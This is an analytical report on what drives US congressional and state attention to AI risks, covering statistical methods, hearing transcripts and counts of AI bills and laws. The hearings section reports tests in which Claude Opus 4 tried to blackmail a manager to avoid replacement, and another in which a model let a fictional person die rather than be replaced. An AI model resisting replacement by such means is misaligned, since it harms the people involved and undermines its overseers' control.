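Counting rules can also differ between countries. In the AI Index, a long debate in Congress counts once however many members mention AI, whereas each member's remarks count separately in the British and Canadian figures. Researchers can check for changes in vocabulary by reading a random sample of documents from each year and counting the relevant ones that the search missed. Classifying documents by meaning avoids fixed keywords, but MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses a language model to classify AGORA documents, warns that the model has its own biases.

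### Records of the possible causes

Usage figures come mostly from companies, which publish them when it suits them. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, and published a few figures in between. Researchers also have to decide which risks a product's users count towards. ChatGPT's users might count towards self-harm, false information and overreliance on AI, while power concentration has no obvious user count. Researchers should make these decisions before looking at the attention data, since otherwise they may be tempted to choose whichever ones fit it best.

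Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, but most of them get those reports from the news, so they are a poor way to separate actual harm from news coverage. *RiskNet* (2026), for example, filters millions of records from news sources in several languages and groups the reports that describe the same event. If reporters become more interested in chatbots, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if the amount of harm stays the same. Lawsuits and complaints to consumer agencies depend less on reporters, although publicity encourages people to file them.

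The ready-made data series on news coverage are too old. The Comparative Agendas Project lists a sample of the *New York Times* index that ends in 2016, a set of front-page stories that ends in 2006 and a series on television news that ends in 2010. Researchers therefore have to search newspaper archives themselves, where changing vocabulary is again a problem.

American lobbying records are more regular. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby the federal government file reports, now quarterly, that list the issues they worked on and their total spending. They do not have to break that spending down by issue, so researchers often measure AI lobbying by the number of organisations that mention AI rather than by dollars spent. State lobbying falls under 50 different sets of rules, which is a serious gap because so much AI legislation is at the state level.

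Expert opinion is the hardest cause to follow over time. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in three rounds, all in late 2025. The rounds let experts reconsider their answers after seeing the group's, so the survey gives only one final rating per risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but mainly about when AI would reach various abilities, so their surveys don't provide a series for each risk either.

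### A regression for attention

With records of attention and its possible causes, a researcher could estimate how much each cause matters while holding the others constant. A suitable regression is

$$A_{r,t} = \alpha_r + \gamma_t + \beta_1 D_{r,t-1} + \beta_2 C_{r,t-1} + \beta_3 M_{r,t-1} + \beta_4 E_{r,t-1} + \varepsilon_{r,t}$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $A_{r,t}$ is the attention share of risk $r$ in period $t$.
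- $D_{r,t-1}$ is deployment in the previous period, such as the number of people using products that create the risk.
- $C_{r,t-1}$ is news coverage of the risk in the previous period.
- $M_{r,t-1}$ is industry money in the previous period, measured by revenue from the products or by lobbying.
- $E_{r,t-1}$ is the experts' rating of the risk in the previous period.
- $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$ are the coefficients that the researcher wants to estimate.
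- $\alpha_r$ is the fixed effect for the risk, which captures everything about it that stays the same over time.
- $\gamma_t$ is the fixed effect for the period, which captures everything that affects all risks equally in that period.
- $\varepsilon_{r,t}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If the attention share is measured in percentage points and deployment in tens of millions of users, a $\beta_1$ of 0.5 means that ten million more users in one period are associated with a share half a point higher in the next. The claim that attention follows use implies a positive $\beta_1$, and the claims about news and experts imply a positive $\beta_2$ and $\beta_4$. For money, $\beta_3$ should have whichever sign the researcher predicted, but a result near zero would be ambiguous because opposite effects can cancel out.

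The causes are measured in the period before attention because a cause has to precede its effect, but the right delay is unclear. A committee can hold a hearing within weeks of a scandal, but most state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so a scandal in July may not produce a bill until January. A regression with a three-month delay could find that news affects hearings but not bills just because three months is too short for the bills to appear.

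Fixed effects make the comparison fairer. Some risks always get more attention because they are easier to write laws about, and $\alpha_r$ accounts for this by comparing each risk with itself at other times. Similarly, $\gamma_t$ accounts for election years and legislative calendars. But fixed effects also remove some of the variation the researcher wants to study. If each risk has only one expert rating, which never changes, its effect can't be separated from $\alpha_r$, so $\beta_4$ can't be estimated. Dropping $\alpha_r$ makes an estimate possible, but only by comparing 24 risks that differ in many other ways. Likewise, if the release of ChatGPT made legislators more interested in every AI risk at once, $\gamma_t$ would absorb that increase, and the estimated effect of deployment would exclude it.

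The equation also leaves out demonstrated capability. If legislators respond to what AI systems can do, and more capable systems attract more users, the estimate of $\beta_1$ will wrongly include part of the effect of capability. Adding test results as another term would help, but many risks, including power concentration, have no standard test.

### Two causes that rise together

The following numbers are invented. They describe one risk from a popular chatbot over four half-years.

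| Half-year | Users (millions) | News stories | Attention share in the next half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 4% |
| 2 | 20 | 200 | 6% |
| 3 | 30 | 300 | 8% |
| 4 | 40 | 400 | 10% |

The share could depend only on use, at 2 plus 0.2 for every million users. It could depend only on news, at 2 plus 0.02 for every story. Or it could depend on both, at 2 plus 0.1 for every million users and 0.01 for every story. All three explanations fit every row exactly, so no statistical method can show which is right with these data.

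Suppose that in the fifth half-year the chatbot has 50 million users but reporters have lost interest and write only 100 stories. This row is more informative than the first four together because the possible explanations predict different values for the next attention share: 12% if only use matters, 4% if only news matters, and 8% if both matter equally.

Real causes are rarely so perfectly matched, but it is enough for them to be close. When a regression includes two causes whose correlation is $\rho$, the variance of each estimated coefficient is larger than it would be with uncorrelated causes by a factor of

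$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.95, the researcher needs roughly ten times as much data for the same precision as with uncorrelated variables. That much history doesn't exist yet for AI.

More data would not solve the problem of a common cause. A more capable model can lead to new products, headlines, revenue and expert worry within a few months. Even if legislators responded only to the capability itself, all four would still come before policy attention, and a researcher without a measure of capability could mistake any of them for the cause of that attention.

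One cause may also work through another. For example, products may attract legislators' attention only because they lead to scandals. In that case, a regression that controls for news coverage would show almost no effect of deployment, because it compares products with equal coverage, even though the scandals would not have happened without the products. Leaving out news coverage would give an estimate closer to the total effect of deployment. This makes it harder to decide between the claims about use and news, because both could be true of the same event.

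### Which series moves first

Vector autoregression is a method for studying several series that may affect each other. Instead of choosing one as the outcome, the researcher predicts each series from the past values of all of them. With only attention and news coverage, and a delay of one period, the equations are

$$A_t = a_1 + b_{11} A_{t-1} + b_{12} C_{t-1} + u_t$$

$$C_t = a_2 + b_{21} A_{t-1} + b_{22} C_{t-1} + v_t$$

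Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants, the $b$ terms measure how strongly each past value predicts the present one, and $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the errors. The important coefficients are $b_{12}$, which links past news to present attention, and $b_{21}$, which links past attention to present news. If $b_{12}$ is clearly different from zero and $b_{21}$ is not, news leads attention. If both are clearly different from zero, each series helps to predict the other.

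News predicts attention in this sense if past news improves a forecast of attention based on past attention alone. The forecast must include past attention because both series may simply be growing. Economists call this relationship Granger causality, after Clive Granger, who proposed the test in 1969, but it is weaker than ordinary causation. House committees normally announce hearings at least a week ahead, and reporters often write about a hearing before it happens. In weekly data, news would then predict hearings even though the decision to hold the hearing had caused the news. Lobbying has the same problem, since companies may hire lobbyists when they learn that a bill is coming.

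The method works best with frequent observations. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) applied it to tweets by members of Congress and the public in 2013 and 2014. Legislators were more likely to follow public discussion of an issue than to lead it, even when the researchers controlled for the media. They also responded more to their own supporters than to the general public. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff) used the same method for AI and found that public discussion led federal policymakers' attention to AI in general. But posting a message takes a politician almost no effort, so these results may not apply to hearings or laws.

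Data on laws and hearings are much thinner. The period from December 2022, the first full month after ChatGPT's release, through November 2026 has 48 months. If a vector autoregression includes attention and four possible causes, with delays of up to three months, each equation has 16 coefficients to estimate from 45 usable months. Lobbying reports are only quarterly, and a single expert survey is not a time series. Researchers can use vector autoregression to compare news coverage, public discussion and perhaps hearings, but not to test all the claims against each other.

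### Events that separate the causes

The best evidence would come from natural experiments, events outside the researcher's control that change one possible cause and leave the others roughly as they were. For example, a company might reveal a dangerous capability without launching a product. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a program that writes text, but withheld the full version until November because it feared misuse. In June, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes. This looks like attention to a demonstrated capability, but a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had spread widely in May, and GPT-2 had received a lot of news coverage. The case helps rule out revenue as a cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of the capability from the effect of the news.

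Comparing places where a product launched at different times could help isolate its effect on attention. Meta's AI assistant, for instance, became available in the United States in 2023 and in the European Union in 2025, although officials in both places could read about it from the start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attention to the risks of such a product rises from 5% to 11% where people can use it and from 5% to 8% where they can't. The product's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 3 percentage points. This assumes that attention would otherwise have grown equally in both places. That is doubtful when a company delays a launch because of local rules, as companies often do in Europe, so a launch delayed for translation would make a better test.

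Researchers can isolate the effect of news coverage by looking for times when an unrelated event displaces it. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg did this in 2007 for about 5,000 natural disasters around the world. They found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't change how much help victims need, so they probably affect relief by reducing coverage of the disaster. A similar study of AI could compare incidents of similar severity in busy and quiet news weeks, as long as its list of incidents didn't come from the news.

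Researchers can sometimes test a possible cause by changing it themselves. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information and others only described the organisation. Their 2024 LSE summary, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, reports that the stories were as persuasive as the expert information. Because the researchers controlled what each office received, a new product or scandal can't explain the result. But responding to an email is a much smaller commitment than introducing a bill, and an office that reads about a risk may still do nothing about it.

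## What have congressional hearings on AI been about?

Congress held few hearings on AI before 2023, so the fullest record of early federal attention to AI comes from the executive branch. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had posted on AI.gov as its key strategic documents. They total about 2,300 pages and include budgets, technical reports, requests for public comment and lists of ethical principles. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and people they mention. He calculated each topic's share within each document so that a few very long reports would not dominate.

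Almost all the documents mention innovation (59 of 63) and ethics (57), and 37 mention geopolitics. But innovation is the most-mentioned theme in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. The most common problem they discuss is that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits, while fairness, inequality, human rights and similar concerns make up only about 16% of the problems discussed. Ethics often had an economic purpose too, because agencies wanted people to trust AI so that they would adopt it.

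Scandals had little visible influence. Schiff found 274 mentions of events that might have drawn officials' attention, and nearly 96% were about topics such as technical advances, business adoption or military competition. Only ten documents mention a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had reported wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes. The documents also contain almost no warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

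Federal agencies therefore worked on AI for years before any chatbot had a mass audience, mostly because they expected economic and military gains. This is similar to the early promotion of nuclear power, and it counts against the idea that policy attention comes only after a product is popular. But voice assistants and facial recognition were already in wide use, so agencies were not acting in the absence of AI products. Schiff did all the labelling himself, so we don't know how far another reader would agree with him. He also did not study hearings, where legislators may have reacted to scandals that agencies left out of their strategy papers.

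### Witnesses at AI hearings

The longest-running count for Congress is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). It records five witness appearances at AI hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025, with repeat witnesses counted each time they testified. In total, it records 425 appearances at 107 hearings, or about four per hearing. Stanford HAI searched hearing titles and descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "automation", then checked by hand that AI was the main subject. Like the hearing datasets described earlier, this count misses discussions of AI at hearings on other subjects.

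The number of AI witnesses increased sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT came out, which fits the claim that attention follows use. It also fits the claims that attention follows news coverage or capability, because 2023 brought many AI stories and a much better model, GPT-4. Later figures fit the claim about use poorly. ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold between late 2023 and late 2025, yet Congress heard 22% fewer AI witnesses in 2025 than in 2023. The arrival of a new kind of product may matter more to Congress than how many people use it. Members may also have needed fewer introductory hearings once they knew the subject and had bills to work on.

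Stanford HAI also reports where the witnesses came from. Each Congress lasts two years, but the last column covers only about the first year of the 119th.

| Witnesses from | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 19% | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 35% | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 17% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Other | 26% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 38% |

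Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although "other", which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, is slightly larger. Industry's share had already doubled before ChatGPT's release and did not rise in the two years after it, so revenue from chatbots can't explain the whole trend. There were also only five witnesses in 2017, so one or two people could change the early percentages a lot. Academics' share had fallen to 15 percent by 2025, but that was still about 15 people, three times the total number of witnesses in 2017.

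A witness list is a poor guide to what was discussed at a hearing, because it only shows whom the committee wanted to hear or whom the members of each party could agree to invite. An executive may talk about biological weapons, and a professor may talk about research grants. Stanford HAI sorted the witnesses by the subject of the hearing and found that general AI governance had the most (113), followed by national security and defense (74). In the House, 49 witnesses appeared at hearings on national security, 36 on finance and the economy, and 20 on risks to users and their rights. These counts suggest that Congress was not mainly concerned with consumer products. However, "general AI governance", which accounts for more than a quarter of the witnesses, could cover anything from chatbots to human extinction.

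### Six Senate hearings on oversight

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes transcripts of six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings lasted 15 hours in total and had 21 witnesses.

| Hearing | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Rules for AI | Executives of OpenAI and IBM; the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus |
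| July 2023 | Principles for regulation | The head of Anthropic; the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| September 2023 | Legislation | Executives of Nvidia and Microsoft; a law professor |
| January 2024 | The future of journalism | Two media trade associations; the head of Condé Nast; a journalism professor |
| April 2024 | Election deepfakes | New Hampshire's secretary of state; the heads of three AI companies |
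| September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Former employees of OpenAI and Google; two policy researchers |

Leach listed the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses and senators shared. She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests.

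Her examples show how a forecast can lose its caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told the senators that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Russell valued artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, at $14 quadrillion at least. Blumenthal also thought that "superhuman" AI might be only a couple of years away, but he did not expect anyone to pause its development, although Bengio, Russell and others had urged a pause.

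Leach argues that this talk of the future distracted senators from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and environmental damage. If so, deployed products were not the main subject even in the year and a half after ChatGPT became famous. But her method cannot establish that, because she looked for shared visions of technological progress and did not measure how much of the 15 hours went to them. The journalism hearing was largely about AI companies' use of news articles, which was already happening. The hearing on election deepfakes looks like a response to a focusing event, a robocall three months earlier that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary.

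The July 2023 hearing is better evidence for the influence of experts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. No such attack had been carried out with AI's help, and all three witnesses were known for their concern about advanced AI. Amodei's company also sold an AI product, so his testimony counts as both expert warning and industry influence.

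Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but this depends on who counts as industry. Eight of the 21 witnesses on her list were working for technology companies, including the heads of firms that detect deepfakes, who want different things from Congress than OpenAI does. The number rises to 13 if we include academics with company ties and people who had left the industry, such as William Saunders, who testified about what he saw as OpenAI's failings.

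### China and state rules in 2025

Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025 and chose the subjects of hearings. In April, a House science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In May, the Senate Commerce Committee held one called "Winning the AI Race". Altman, who had suggested two years earlier that the government license the most powerful models, testified that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous. Later that month, a House subcommittee discussed AI regulation and American leadership while Republicans were trying to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium from a spending bill on July 1.

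Rivalry with China may be a separate cause of policy attention from use, news, money, expert estimates and capability, but its effect is hard to isolate. DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's American download chart in January 2025, so a hearing about DeepSeek was also about a popular product. State rules were on the agenda because states had begun to regulate products, and AI companies had money at stake in the outcome.

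One hearing mixed these subjects. On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) met to discuss why the United States must lead in AI. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), the hearing transcript, is largely about that topic. The chairman, John Moolenaar, compared AI to the space race and promoted his bill to track advanced chips after their sale. But Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, used his opening statement to show a therapy chatbot encouraging a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents. He then played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI that has escaped human control, and announced a bill that would require AGI to follow human values and the law.

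The witnesses also raised loss of control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that the United States was in two races. One was an ordinary contest with China for money and power, and the other was a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, which he described as humanity against time. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test for loss of control. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, described a test in which researchers let the company's latest model, Claude Opus 4, read invented emails implying that a manager who was having an affair would soon replace it with another system. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail him.

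Of the first eight members to ask questions, two asked about such tests. Krishnamoorthi raised one that Anthropic had published the week before, in which a model let a fictional person die rather than be replaced. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about the blackmail. Other members asked about chip exports, deepfakes in information warfare, the moratorium on state rules, autonomous weapons and the energy supply. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a Transformer newsletter published that week, reports that Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether a country could lose control of a superintelligent system that the world would then have to contain. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI that automates AI research.

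The forecaster Peter Wildeford called this hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", according to thezvi's newsletter post *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Transformer, another newsletter, found the focus on beating China unsurprising and welcomed the attention to safety, but thezvi thought members were still far too preoccupied with China. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, for example, took in the warning but treated it mainly as a reason to beat China. He said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", then asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad and whether too much safety would slow the country down.

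The tests of Claude are relevant to the claim about demonstrated capability. Claude was on sale, but the behaviour had appeared only in artificial experiments and had hurt nobody. Members still brought it up at a hearing within weeks, but the committee had called that hearing to discuss China, and one witness worked for the company that ran the tests. The results therefore explain some of the questions but not why the hearing took place.

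Two witnesses argued that Congress should not wait for a disaster. Beall told the House Select Committee on the CCP that light regulation of nuclear power may have led to an accident, and then to rules so strict that the country lost much of the industry. Clark feared the same sequence in AI. This argument for making rules early is unusual because it appeals to members who dislike regulation.

### Chatbots, war and "destruction"

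In September 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on a deployed product, AI chatbots. It heard from parents whose teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The hearing followed the parents' lawsuits and the press coverage of them, so it is better evidence that focusing events influence policy attention than that product use does.

By the following spring, members were raising nearly everything at once. On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, on AI and American power. A news story posted as the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes what worried them:

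- James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal employees were giving chatbots sensitive government data.
- William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to use a person's likeness in pornography.
- John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force.
- Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's energy consumption.
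- Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction".

The first two worries concern products in everyday use, while Crane's question concerns a projected risk. The two worries about war are harder to classify because the military uses AI but is not a consumer. Not everyone was worried. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

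Many members also mentioned Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently announced but offered only to selected customers because it could break into computer systems. Few people could use it, so the members' concern came from its demonstrated capability, and partly from news coverage of the announcement, rather than from its use. But the story doesn't show how the subcommittee divided its time, since a reporter has good reason to choose the most alarming quotations.

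### Scoring every member's views on AGI

Hearings involve only the members of the relevant committee who attend. In January 2026 an amateur analyst tried to cover all of Congress by having the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously members took AGI, how much they feared for humanity's survival and how much they focused on China. The search found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously, though most of those who feared for humanity's survival were Democrats. Most members who had spoken about AI mentioned China.

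These results are suggestive at best. A member for whom no quotation was found may still have an opinion, and may even have stated it. The analyst checked many of the quotations against their sources and looked over some of the scores, but did not systematically compare the scores with human ratings. Some classifications look doubtful. Burlison is listed as taking AGI seriously, but in the quotation given for him he says only that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies. Tokuda's listing rests on very few statements, including her question at the June 2025 hearing. Since a single hearing can change a member's score, the scores are weak independent confirmation of what the hearings show.

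The 151 are probably the most reliable part of the exercise, because finding quotations takes less judgment than scoring them. But vivid exchanges at a few hearings can make Congress as a whole look more engaged with AGI than it is.

### Products, China and expert warnings

The release of ChatGPT is the most likely reason Congress began holding so many more AI hearings in 2023. Products explain the subjects of those hearings less well. Hearings about a particular product or use, such as chatbots or election deepfakes, tended to follow a publicised harm rather than growth in the number of users.

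Rivalry with China explains more of the 2025 hearings. It appeared in the titles of several hearings, and members used it to argue both for export controls and against state regulation. The change of party control probably contributed to this focus, since Blumenthal, a Democrat, had led the Senate oversight hearings and Republicans chose the subjects afterwards. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Democrats on the China committee also spoke of a race with China. There is also a selection problem, because a committee created to study competition with China will hold hearings about China whatever else is happening in AI.

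Expert warnings have also had an influence, though a smaller one. Committees invited people who gave such warnings, and some members repeated them. In 2025 and 2026, members most often raised these dangers by citing what a model had done in a test rather than experts' probability estimates. This suggests that demonstrated capabilities drew more attention than forecasts, although senators discussed superhuman AI in 2023 without any such test.

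The focus on China may also affect how members see the risks that experts rate highly. At the June 2025 hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to develop superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else. Many experts would consider that a dangerous concentration of power, but Torres presented it as a reason for the United States to develop superintelligence first.

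## What do counts of bills and laws show?

Most American AI laws come from state legislatures. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) counts one state AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 150 in 2025. The federal government enacted 25 AI laws in that decade. The state totals in the 2026 edition add up to 416 laws since 2016. More than a third of them date from 2025, and 62 come from California.

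The number of state AI bills has grown faster than the number of laws. MultiState recorded fewer than 200 bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of bills rose by 90%, but the number that became law rose by 46%, from 99 to 145, so the share that passed fell from 16% to 12%. The friction theory of Jones and colleagues would predict this.

The jump in 2024 came in the second round of legislative sessions after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT came out only weeks before most legislatures met for 2023, so legislators had little time to write bills about it that year. The totals are consistent with a response to a new product. But they combine laws on chatbots, self-driving cars, fake images and school curricula, so they can't show which problems legislators were responding to.

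### Why trackers disagree

Counts for a single year can differ by a factor of almost six. The lowest count of 2025 bills is in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), which lists 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, public education and workforce training. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at New York University, counts only enacted laws and lists 159. It treats AI as one of eight areas of technology law and counts data centers separately.

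Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* cites an estimate by the National Conference of State Legislatures of more than 1,000 AI bills. IAPP cites the Conference's narrower count of bills aimed at the private sector, which rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025.

| Count for 2025 | Bills | Laws | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | Anything related to AI, including study groups and self-driving cars |
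| National Conference of State Legislatures, all AI | Over 1,000 | About 100 | AI-focused measures |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, private sector | 589 | Not given | Bills aimed at private companies |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | About 9% of the bills | Bills that could affect private AI development and use |
| Brennen and colleagues | Not given | 159 | AI laws, without data center laws |
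| Stanford HAI | Not given | 150 | Laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" |

The three highest totals for laws are close, but they probably don't cover the same laws. Stanford HAI's count would miss a ban on fake nude images that uses a term such as "synthetic media", and would include a budget that mentions AI once. Totals also depend on when the count was made. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gave 136 laws from 1,136 bills in November 2025, when seven legislatures were still in session. In some states, including New York, legislators introduce the same proposal in both chambers. MultiState counts the two New York versions as two bills but one law, which makes the share of proposals that pass look lower than it is.

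The choice of tracker also affects which problem appears to have received the most attention from legislators in 2025. Of the 136 laws in MultiState's November list, 65 concern deepfakes. Gluck and colleagues exclude most such laws because they are usually changes to criminal or election law. The largest category in their data is the government's own use of AI, at about 15% of bills, followed by automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, at about 12%. Chatbots account for about 4%.

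### Fewer laws by mid-2026

States had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws by July 1, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. At the same point in 2025, they had enacted 121 AI laws and 27 data center laws, and the totals for that full year were 159 and 37. The number of states with a new AI law fell from 39 to 29.

Tech Policy Press suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some states. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding. The legislative calendar is a simpler explanation, since Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years. Stanford HAI credits Texas with 12 AI laws in 2025, which equals the gap between 121 and 109, although the figures come from different trackers.

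The July total is not final, since California passed several more laws in September. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reported on December 1 that nearly every state that held a legislative session had introduced AI legislation, but it did not give a total.

### One subject after another

The leading subject of AI legislation has changed almost every year. Only five states had laws on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that 15 more took up similar measures that year. In 2025, deepfakes of all kinds accounted for nearly half of MultiState's list, and *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) lists nonconsensual intimate imagery as one of the year's main themes. Companion chatbots and data centers came next. The New York University researchers counted two laws on companion chatbots among the 159 AI laws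 of 2025 (1%) and 14 among the 109 from the first half of 2026 (13%).

| Subject | When the product spread | When state laws multiplied | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | 2022–23, with easy image and voice generators | 2024 | A presidential election and the fake Biden robocall |
| Intimate deepfakes | From late 2017, and faster in 2022–23 | 2024–25 | Fake nude images of schoolgirls and of Taylor Swift |
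| Companion chatbots | 2022–23 | 2026 | Lawsuits by bereaved parents |
| Data centers | From 2023, with the boom in AI construction | 2026 | Local protests and rising electricity bills |

Chatbot laws came about two years after the wave of election deepfake laws, even though image generators, voice generators and chatbots all became popular within about a year of each other. Public use may be necessary for legislation, but it doesn't by itself explain why the deepfake laws came first.

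A lack of existing law might explain part of the difference between deepfakes and companion chatbots. Election officials and prosecutors could fit deepfakes into statutes on campaign advertising and sexual images, whereas no state had a statute on emotional attachment to software. However, a companion chatbot law can be short. New York's first one mainly requires companies to tell users they are not talking to a person and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm.

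### Companion chatbots from launch to law

Replika, an early companion chatbot, launched in 2017. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022 and had about 20 million monthly users by 2024. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, surveyed American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once.

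In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, cited Setzer's death when he introduced SB 243 in January 2025. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died that April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August.

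| Event | Date | Months after Character.AI opened |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI opens to the public | September 16, 2022 | 0 |
| Sewell Setzer dies | February 28, 2024 | 17 |
| His mother sues | October 22, 2024 | 25 |
| Padilla introduces SB 243 in California | January 30, 2025 | 28 |
| Utah enacts a law on mental health chatbots | March 25, 2025 | 30 |
| New York enacts a companion chatbot law | May 9, 2025 | 32 |
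| Adam Raine's parents sue | August 26, 2025 | 35 |
| California enacts SB 243 | October 13, 2025 | 37 |
| Senators introduce the federal GUARD Act | October 28, 2025 | 37 |
| California enacts a second, stricter law | September 10, 2026 | 48 |

California's first bill came 28 months after the product but only 100 days after the first lawsuit. SB 243 became law less than a year after that lawsuit. It requires operators to tell users who might reasonably think otherwise that a companion chatbot is not human, and to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Operators must also remind minors every three hours to take a break.

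Short gaps between harms and laws can arise by chance, so these intervals alone don't show that the harms caused the laws. If a chatbot harm made the news every six months, a law passed on a random date would come an average of three months after the latest harm. The gap after the first lawsuit is harder to explain this way because there had been no earlier American lawsuit of this kind. But most legislatures begin their sessions in January, so legislators who had decided to act for some other reason would probably have introduced their bills then too.

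The 2023 and 2024 sessions are more informative, because no state passed a companion chatbot law in them even though Character.AI and ChatGPT already had millions of users. New York and California both passed one in the first session after Garcia sued. A Belgian man's suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot had made news in March 2023, but there was no comparable response in the United States. This suggests that a death influences legislators more when it happens in their own country and leads to a lawsuit there.

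Utah's law fits this account less well. The state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and the office chose mental health as its first subject before Garcia sued. Even earlier, in February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risks to children, and no publicised death had prompted the order.

The number of chatbot bills then grew quickly. In early 2026 there were 78 in 27 states. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 in 34 states by August, and the Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes the tracker, counted about 126 in 37 states by November. *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (MultiState, 2026) attributes the interest to high-profile incidents in the news and describes state hearings where legislators heard about users who had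 come to rely on chatbots.

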